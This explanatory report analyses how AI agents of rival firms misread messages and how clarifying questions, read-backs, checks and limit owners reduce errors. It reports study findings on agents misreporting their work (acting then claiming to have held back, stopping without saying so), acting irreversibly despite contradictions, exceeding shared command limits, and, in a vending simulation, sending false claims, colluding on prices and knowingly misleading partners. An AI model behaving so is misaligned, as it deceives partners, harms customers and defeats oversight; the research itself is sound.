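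|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools, goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Using tools, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Repairing code, goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Repairing code, input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On the tool tasks, learning the goal early was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it halfway through the run hardly helped. The abstract's claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer is true for inputs on the tool tasks but not for code repair, where even a very late answer helped. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points mean little.

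Gulati and colleagues attribute this to commitment. They argue that an answer is worth at most its value at the start multiplied by r, the share of actions so far that didn't depend on the missing fact. At the dock, B can load the truck and plan the route without knowing the exact hour, so a question then keeps almost all its value. Once the truck is on the road, r starts to fall. With the numbers used earlier, asking is still worthwhile as long as r is above a quarter.

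#### Choosing the question that tells most

A good question should change what the agent believes. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used this idea to train a small model that asks users questions during customer-service tasks. In simplified form, the reward for a question was

log P(goal | question and answer) − log P(goal).

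P is the probability that the model assigns to the user's true goal, which the researchers know during training. A question earns a reward only if the answer raises P. The simulated user revealed information only when the question was specific, so the model couldn't earn rewards with vague questions.

Across five agent models, the trained questioner raised the average success rate from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent. It asked 1.2 questions per task and added only 0.3 steps. An untrained model nearly five times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered success, to 23.0 per cent. The researchers also tried rewarding questions that another model judged good, but this lowered one agent's success from 15.4 per cent without questions to 13.2 per cent. Questions that look sensible can therefore still make an agent less successful.

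That agent reached only 18.0 per cent when it received the user's full intentions at the start. Most of its failures came from incompetence, in the sense used earlier, which asking questions can't fix.

Information gain also doesn't account for the harm a mistake would do. In the dock example, B's 5 per cent doubt about the hour amounts to 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and its 20 per cent doubt about the door amounts to 0.72 bits. An agent that considered only information gain would ask about the pallets' door first. B also has to multiply by L, the loss from a mistake.

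#### Asking too much

Dutta and colleagues tested what happens when a model asks for clarification freely. They gave GPT-5.4 ambiguous questions and a simulated user with a fixed list of preferences. If the model asked about one of these preferences, the user answered. If the model answered based on a wrong assumption, the user corrected it and the conversation continued. The table shows the results on AmbigQA, a test of general-knowledge questions with more than one reading.

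| | No guidance | Told to ask about ambiguity | Told when to ask and when to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.5% | 59.8% | 64.7% |
| Wrong assumptions per conversation | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions per conversation | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Average length in turns | 1.90 | 4.20 | 2.10 |

Telling the model to ask prevented about two thirds of the wrong assumptions, but it also made conversations more than twice as long and lowered accuracy. Accuracy also fell on a test of database queries, from 66.2 to 61.7 per cent, but rose slightly on a test of drawing charts, from 69.5 to 70.1 per cent. The prompt in the last column came from reviewing conversations in which the model had asked too many or too few questions.

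This test favours acting, because the user corrects a wrong answer in roughly one more turn. In the rule, L is then about as small as c, so a question is hardly worth asking. When a truck blocks the dock for an hour, that hour can't be recovered. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence against asking about the dock, but the repeated questions would be a nuisance in any setting.

Models can also ask about the wrong things. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, to choose between asking and answering. It asked for clarification on 41 per cent of the clear questions and only 33 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Forcing it to ask every time lowered its answer-quality score from 0.31 to 0.18.

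Li, Wu and Meng then trained the model with a reward for informative questions, a bonus for asking when the request was ambiguous and a penalty for asking when it was clear. After training, the model asked for clarification on 87 per cent of the ambiguous requests and 26 per cent of the clear ones, and its score rose to 0.80. This suggests that a model can learn when to ask, at least when somebody has labelled enough examples as clear or ambiguous.

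#### Asking too little

By default, models more often ask too little than too much. Gulati and colleagues ran three models on office tasks with incomplete instructions and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but it asked nothing in almost half the sessions. In some tasks, though, the agent could succeed without the missing detail, so not asking wasn't always a mistake. When the models did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through and Claude's 50 per cent, which is late for a question about the goal.

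GPT-5.2 asked more questions than Claude but completed only 3 per cent of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11 per cent. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.2's questions did harm.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the decision to hold back more directly in *AGENTABSTAIN*, giving 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. The agent could go ahead with one task in each pair. In the other, the researchers changed one detail, for example by removing a needed fact or adding a contradictory instruction, so that the agent should refuse or ask. On average, the models were right 80.6 per cent of the time when they should act and 59.1 per cent when they shouldn't. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at holding back than at acting.

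The harm a mistake could do also had little effect on whether the models held back. They held back correctly 58.5 per cent of the time when the task meant changing something, such as sending an e-mail or deleting a file, and 61.8 per cent when it called only for a report. The ask-or-act rule calls for more questions before an action that is hard to undo, but seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

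In some tasks the problem appeared only while the agent was working. In 74 per cent of failures on these tasks, the agent had already seen the problem in a tool's reply and carried on anyway. Being better at spotting ambiguity wouldn't have helped much. The harness would have had to stop the action, for example by refusing to book a slot until the time zone was confirmed.

### Loops and wrong answers

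Dutta and colleagues describe how a conversation can stall because the model keeps asking questions. In one pattern, the user explains that "why" means how something was possible, not what motivated it, and the model keeps asking questions that divide that answer into finer and finer cases. In other patterns, the model asks the user to confirm something it has already understood, or reopens a settled point in different words.

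Two agents could keep questioning each other for longer than a person would tolerate. For example, B asks which time zone A means, A says London, B asks whether that includes summer time, and A asks why B needs to know. To prevent this, B's harness can record each answer next to the field it settles and block further questions about that field unless new information contradicts the answer. It can also cap the number of questions per booking. In the customer-service tests by Deng and colleagues, success was highest with a moderate limit on questions and stopped improving or fell when the agent could ask more. A cap that is too low would block useful questions, so the firms have to find the right one by trial.

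A wrong answer can do more damage than another question. Suppose B has read the hour correctly but asks A to confirm it. A guesses, without checking the booking, that B must mean continental time. It answers firmly, and B changes a correct plan into a wrong one.

If this happens in a share w of the cases where B was right, asking pays only when

p × r × L − (1 − p) × w × L > c.

With the dock's numbers, asking is no longer worthwhile once w is above about 2.9 per cent, so B needs to ask a question that A answers reliably. The studies of users provide little evidence on this, because they designed their simulated users to answer truthfully. Agents may not answer as reliably. In Chu and Shen's experiments, small models often claimed to be certain when they had never received the fact they needed.

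As with read-backs, the hour in A's answer should come from A's booking system, not from its model. B can offer both readings in its question instead of only the one it expects, because "You mean 2 our time, right?" encourages A to say yes. B can also ask when A's truck is due to leave and check that this fits the promised hour. If the two answers conflict, asking the same model a third time is unlikely to help, so a person at A's firm should look at the booking.

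### When no answer comes

Questions between agents can also go unanswered, as some did among the coding pairs in CooperBench, where frequent questions were a sign of trouble. At the dock, an unanswered question still costs B 50p, so asking is worthwhile only if A answers at least 31 per cent of the time (0.31 × £1.60 is about 50p). Before asking, B should decide what it will do if A doesn't answer.

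Suppose the truck has to leave at noon to reach the dock by 13:00 London time. B should ask in the morning and set a time, say 11:30, when it will stop waiting. If it gets no reply, it can resend the question once with the same identifier, or try another route, such as phoning the dispatcher. While it waits, it can load the truck, which is useful whichever hour A meant.

If 11:30 passes without an answer, B can act on its own reading and come at 13:00, or take the safer option and wait until 14:00. Coming at 13:00 costs £40 if A is still unloading. Waiting wastes an hour, worth perhaps £10, if the dock was already free. If p is again the chance that B's reading is wrong, the expected cost is p × £40 for coming early and (1 − p) × £10 for waiting. These are equal when p is 20 per cent, so B should wait if it thinks the chance that A meant London time is higher than that, which seems likely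 when an English firm writes only "2".

Acting is sometimes safer than waiting. If B carries food that will spoil within the hour, waiting might cost £200, so B should come early even if it thinks its reading is probably wrong. If both options could do serious harm, B should leave the decision to its principal.

Whatever B decides, it should write to A: "We've had no reply, so our truck will arrive at 13:00 UTC." This gives A a last chance to object and gives both firms a record of what B assumed, though B still shouldn't treat silence from A as agreement.

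Agents don't always send such a message. Liu and colleagues found that in 17.8 per cent of the tasks where the agent should have held back, it took no harmful action but never said that it had stopped or why. In another 2.6 per cent, it acted and then claimed to have held back. If B stopped without telling A, A would leave the dock empty for a truck that never came, and might well mistake that for defection. Some protocols, such as Agent2Agent, let an agent mark a task as waiting for input, so the partner at least knows that the work has paused.

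### Questions between rivals

The rule assumes that the agent counts the whole loss. When two firms are involved, much of the loss from a blocked dock falls on A. If B bears only £10 of the £40, a question is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £10 = 40p to B, so B won't pay 50p to ask it, even though it is worth £1.60 to the two firms together. An agent that looks after its own principal will therefore ask too few questions, even if it isn't trying to cheat.

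A fee for blocking the dock would correct this by making B bear the loss it causes. The prospect of retaliation does the same but costs more. If a blocked hour leads to two retaliations that cost B £20 each, B's own loss rises from £10 to £50 and the question is worth £2.

Rivals may also have reasons to leave a question unanswered. A could ignore B's question to keep the dock free for its own late truck, and later claim that it never saw the question. B could keep asking questions to put off keeping a promise it regrets. The firms can agree that an answer is due within, say, 15 minutes, and that a firm that doesn't answer in time bears the cost of the misunderstanding. B would then need proof that its question arrived, such as an automatic acknowledgement.

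Like read-backs, questions can give a rival information to use in bargaining. If B asks whether it could come at 16:00 instead, A learns that B's schedule has room in it. B reveals almost nothing by asking which time zone A's 14:00 is in.

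## What errors remain when all four remedies are in place?

Suppose A and B now use all four remedies at the dock. The figures here are invented, but they show how the checks combine. Without any checks, B misreads 80 of 1,000 messages. The schema stops 40 of these. A read-back catches 80 per cent of the other 40, which leaves 8. Questions that resolve 80 per cent of those would leave fewer than 2. (Commitments don't reduce the count, because they show who broke a promise and not who misread it.)

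This calculation assumes that errors missed by one check are no harder than others for the next check to catch. But if half of the 40 errors that pass the schema rest on an assumption both agents share, the read-back can't reveal those 20. It catches 16 of the other 20, so 24 errors remain.

| Checks in place | Misreadings left, independent errors | Misreadings left, half of them shared |
|---|---|---|
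| None | 80 | 80 |
| Schema | 40 | 40 |
| Schema and read-back | 8 | 24 |
| Schema, read-back and questions | 1.6 | 20.8 |

If n errors pass the schema, both agents share a fraction h of them, and the read-back catches a fraction c of the rest, the number left is

n × (h + (1 − h)(1 − c)).

With the figures above, a perfect read-back would still leave 20 errors, only 4 fewer than before. Halving the shared fraction to a quarter would leave 16. Once the read-back works fairly well, the firms gain more by making sure it doesn't depend on the same assumptions as the original message.

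For example, clocks in both countries go back on 25 October. The next day, A promises the dock from 14:00 London time, which is now 14:00 UTC. B's model converts the time as if summer time still applied, so B books and reads back 13:00 UTC. A's model makes the same mistake when converting A's plan, so the two times match and A confirms. B's truck arrives an hour early, although A's message was complete and B read it back. Ordinary software with a current time-zone table would have caught the error.

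### How often do agents share a mistake?

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents on retail and finance tasks, 6,000 for each pairing. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, a mid-sized model, and handed its work to the second. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had followed its rules.

| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed, of the tasks on which either did |
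|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90.0% |
| A smaller one from the same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 73.6% |
| One from another vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79.4% |

The two copies of Mistral Small both failed on 36.3 per cent of the tasks, compared with the 14.6 per cent expected if their failures had been independent. Using a different model reduced this overlap, but using one from a different vendor made no reliable further difference. The 73.6 per cent figure is less good than it looks, because the smaller model often failed when the other did not.

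Part of the overlap comes from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent gives the second a worse start. But in another arrangement, two copies that never saw each other's work still both failed about 83 per cent of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Some of the overlap may also arise because some tasks are hard for any model. These agents failed to follow rules rather than misreading messages, so the 90 per cent figure is not an estimate of h, but it suggests that assuming h was one half was not especially pessimistic.

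A read-back fails only if both agents make the same mistake, because two different mistakes wouldn't match. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Models are more likely to make the same mistake when choosing from a short list than when writing free text, so the figure for messages could be lower. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be ones another model can't catch.

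#### Sharing a model and sharing a source

Two agents can also make the same mistake because they consult the same outdated record. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, separated this effect from that of sharing a model. When an agent proposed an action, such as changing a database, two small models checked it against the records, and it went ahead only if both approved. The table shows how often both approved an unsafe action.

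| | Both checks used the same source | The second check used an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

An independent source helped much more than a different model. The modest gain from changing the model may partly come from the second model being more cautious, since it also rejected far more safe actions. The independent source was less useful when it was also out of date. With all sources outdated, two different models still approved 41.4 per cent of the unsafe actions.

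Zheng and colleagues used checkers with about 4 billion parameters, so stronger models would probably approve fewer unsafe actions. An independent source helps only if the checker can interpret its evidence. The advantage of such a source disappeared on questions about financial reports, where the checkers were too weak to judge the answers.

At the dock, A's harness could compare the read-back with the driver's latest position as well as with the schedule A's model used to write the message. A should also not suggest the expected answer. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes this point about software testing, where a second agent adds little if it adopts the first agent's interpretation from its code or explanations. It is still unclear whether two separate copies of one model are independent enough.

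Wrong values that look reasonable, such as 15:00 where A meant 14:00, are especially likely to get through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged an explicit error in 91 per cent of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59 per cent.

### When nobody has the missing fact

In the errors described so far, at least one party could have known the right answer. Now suppose the site manager closes the dock for repairs at 14:00 and tells neither firm. A's message matches its plan and B understands it, but B's truck arrives at a closed dock, and no check on the message could have found the problem.

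Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an exact condition for when agents can avoid such errors. Call everything the agents know y, and let C(x) be the set of acceptable actions when the true state of the world is x. The agents can be sure of acting correctly only if at least one action is acceptable in every state that fits what they know:

⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all states x that fit y.

B does not know whether the dock is open or closed. If B can keep its truck at the depot without harm, doing so is acceptable in both cases, and the condition is met. If the load will spoil, B must use the dock when it is open and go elsewhere when it is closed. No single action is right in both cases, so B has to guess. When k states look the same to an agent and each needs a different action, no way of guessing can guarantee a success rate above 1/k.

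More messages between A and B don't help, because everything they can tell each other follows from what they already know. A question helps only if it reaches someone who knows the missing fact, in this case the site manager.

#### Testing agents with a hidden event

Heng tested this by giving gpt-6-sol a log of 60 changes that three teams had made to a shared setting and asking it to name the current version. The model got all 40 tasks right when it could see the last change. When that change was hidden, three versions were equally possible, and the model got between 12 and 17 right, depending on how long it reasoned. Adding a second agent as verifier gave 13 correct answers. A vote over five attempts also gave 13, though one of its 40 tasks failed for technical reasons. Adding one sentence that stated the current version brought the score back to 40.

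The low scores were built into the test, so they don't indicate how often agents at work lack a decisive fact. The model's stated confidence is more useful to the firms, because it fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45 when the event was hidden, and a harness could have used that drop to trigger a question. But models don't always recognise that a fact is missing. In a follow-up, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly assumed in 76 of 80 tasks that the hidden event had changed nothing.

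### Giving the missing state an owner

Some errors depend on facts that no single agent has. Suppose the site allows the two firms ten truck visits a day between them, and A and B each book six. Each booking appears to be within the limit to the firm making it, but the total is twelve.

Heng proposes giving every such limit an owner, which is software that keeps the total and blocks any action that would exceed it. The experiment used a team of three agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) that shared a limit of 20 commands. Each setup had five runs.

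| Setup | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team that could see the running total | 4 of 5 |
| Software refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 |

Seeing the total lowered the median from 70 commands to 29, still nine over the limit. Heng takes this as evidence that information can't replace ownership. It also suggests a more ordinary failure, since a team that could see the total and still went over probably ignored the limit. Refusal worked under either explanation, and the team made about as much progress on the task.

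In an earlier trial, the software made no difference because it counted a different quantity from the one the limit covered. Software like this can protect only the quantity it counts, so someone still has to identify the right one.

At the dock, the site operator could run a calendar that refuses the eleventh booking. A shouldn't run it, since A could favour its own trucks. Quotas of five visits each would require less trust between the firms, but A couldn't use B's spare visits on a busy day. Heng's agents all worked for one team, so the experiment doesn't show whether rivals would accept an owner or try to bypass it.

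#### Agreements that fail together

Three firms can have a clear agreement between every pair and still have an impossible overall plan. Suppose B agrees to use the dock after A, C after B, and A after C. No read-back between two firms would reveal the problem, because any two of these agreements are compatible and the conflict appears only when all three are combined. Heng draws on a result from database theory, which guarantees that checking each pair is enough if the links between the agents form a tree. Three firms that each deal with the other two form a loop, but they can remove it by all booking through one calendar instead.

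In a test of this problem, agents matched terms from several vocabularies, but each agent saw only two vocabularies at a time. When their results were merged, 9 of 40 tasks contained a contradiction that appeared only when several vocabularies were compared together. Checking the vocabularies in pairs found none of these contradictions, while checking the whole network of matches found all nine. They were harder to repair, as the agents deleted 47 matches to remove them and average accuracy fell slightly.

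#### Facts that change after the check

A fact can change after an agent has correctly read it back. B may confirm a 14:00 booking in the morning, and A's dispatcher may then move the booking at 11:00. Heng tested this in simulated telephone support by changing a fact after the agent had read it. With ordinary checks on its next action, the agent acted on the old figure in all ten runs. It never did so when the software also compared the version the agent had read with the current one.

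Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness when they changed a database between the last check and the action. Systems that relied only on earlier checks all let through the same 12 unsafe actions in 36 runs. A system that checked every condition and made the change in one indivisible step let through none in 216 runs. A truck journey can't be one indivisible step, but B's software can check the booking's version number just before the truck leaves.

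### When a partner acts in bad faith

All these errors can happen between agents that mean well. A rival's agent might also write vaguely to keep its options open, claim a misunderstanding after breaking a promise, or ask questions to gain time. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on what agents with separate interests write to each other, but doesn't measure these three tactics separately.

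The study covered 2,583 emails from 20 runs of Vending-Bench Arena, involving 13 models. In this simulation, agents, usually four at a time, each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a year. They compete for customers and can trade with each other. They were told to make a profit and were neither encouraged nor forbidden to deceive.

#### How the emails got their labels

Claude Sonnet 4.6 first sorted the emails without being told which models had written them. It checked for threats, manipulation, and open or tacit collusion on prices. Next, a model picked out factual claims, and ordinary software compared them with the simulation's records. Any email with a materially false claim counted as misaligned, whatever its first label. Finally, a model checked a summary of the sender's reasoning for intent.

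Of the emails, 12.6 per cent counted as misaligned, with at least some in all 20 runs. About 65 per cent of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, and about 21 per cent involved collusion. Price-fixing harms customers, not the partner who joins in, so the 12.6 per cent isn't a rate of cheating between agents. Leaving out the false claims, misaligned emails still appeared in 17 of the 20 runs.

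Repeating the whole procedure with two other models gave similar rates, 11.5 and 10.4 per cent. Human validation was limited to 50 emails, labelled by one of the researchers, who had also written the labelling rules. The first step agreed with 92 per cent of these labels but found only 57 per cent of the emails the researcher considered misaligned, so the true rate could well be higher.

#### What the labels show about intent

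Li and colleagues had reasoning summaries for 218 of the misaligned emails. Only 33 of those summaries confirmed that the agent intended the misconduct, mostly in cases of collusion. Of the 218 emails, 131 contained false factual claims. The main judge confirmed intent in none of these, and the other two judges confirmed it in four or five. But in 69 emails that had passed as harmless, the summaries showed the agent knowingly misleading its partner. Summaries leave out much of a model's reasoning, so intent may have been more common than these counts suggest.

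Many of the false claims could have been accidents. Most concerned past actions, such as whether the agent had paid. Agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records, and in 73 per cent of cases they had opened those records within the previous simulated day. Li and colleagues found that agents made 56.9 per cent of the transfers they promised in misaligned emails, compared with 31.5 per cent of those they promised in other emails. The senders of misaligned emails were therefore probably able to keep their promises, but they could still have misremembered what they had done.

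Their partners could not see their reasoning, only that a claim was false. After receiving a misaligned email from a partner, an agent had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. This is a correlation, but it also held when the researchers compared each agent with itself (1.42 times). If the effect is causal, an honest mistake about a payment could start an exchange of lies, much as a misread hour started the feud at the dock.

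The manipulation label is the closest to deliberate vagueness, because it covers misleading statements that nobody can prove false. Manipulation and threats together made up only about 14 per cent of the misaligned emails. The judges' differences in interpretation were mostly about manipulation, so this part of the count is the least certain.

### Which excuses still work?

Each remedy rules out a particular excuse, but a bad-faith partner can also misuse it.

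| Remedy | Excuse it rules out | How a partner can misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Typed message | "You didn't give a time zone" | Enter a false hour that passes the schema |
| Commitment | "That was only a plan" | Promise something nobody can test |
| Read-back | "We thought you meant our time" | Confirm a reading it knows is wrong, then demand the fee |
| Clarifying question | "We weren't sure, so we guessed" | Keep asking in order to delay |

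The read-back is the most effective remedy against a false claim of misunderstanding, because it records how B understood the message. B can still blame a traffic jam, but a tracker on the truck can show whether that is true.

Read-backs also expose deliberate vagueness before it does harm. If A writes "the dock should be clear around 2", B can ask A to confirm 13:00 UTC. If A doesn't give a definite answer, B has no promise to rely on and can plan accordingly. To deter A from deliberately confirming a wrong hour, the firms can agree that A gets no fee if B acted on a wrong hour that A confirmed.

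A partner can still hide occasional cheating among honest mistakes. With the invented figures from earlier, an honest B without any checks would misread 4 of 50 messages on average, so a dishonest B that never misread anything could push in four times and plead a misunderstanding each time without standing out. When only 24 misreadings in 1,000 remain, an honest partner would misread four or more of 50 messages only about 3 per cent of the time. Four pleas would then look suspicious, but one false plea in 50 messages would still seem normal.

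This calculation treats misreadings as independent, but an honest agent with a wrong time-zone table would make the same mistake every day. A should therefore consider B's reasons as well as the number of excuses. If B gives the same reason each time, the firms can correct the table or add a field, and B can't use that excuse again. If B instead gives a new reason after every correction, bad luck becomes a less likely explanation.
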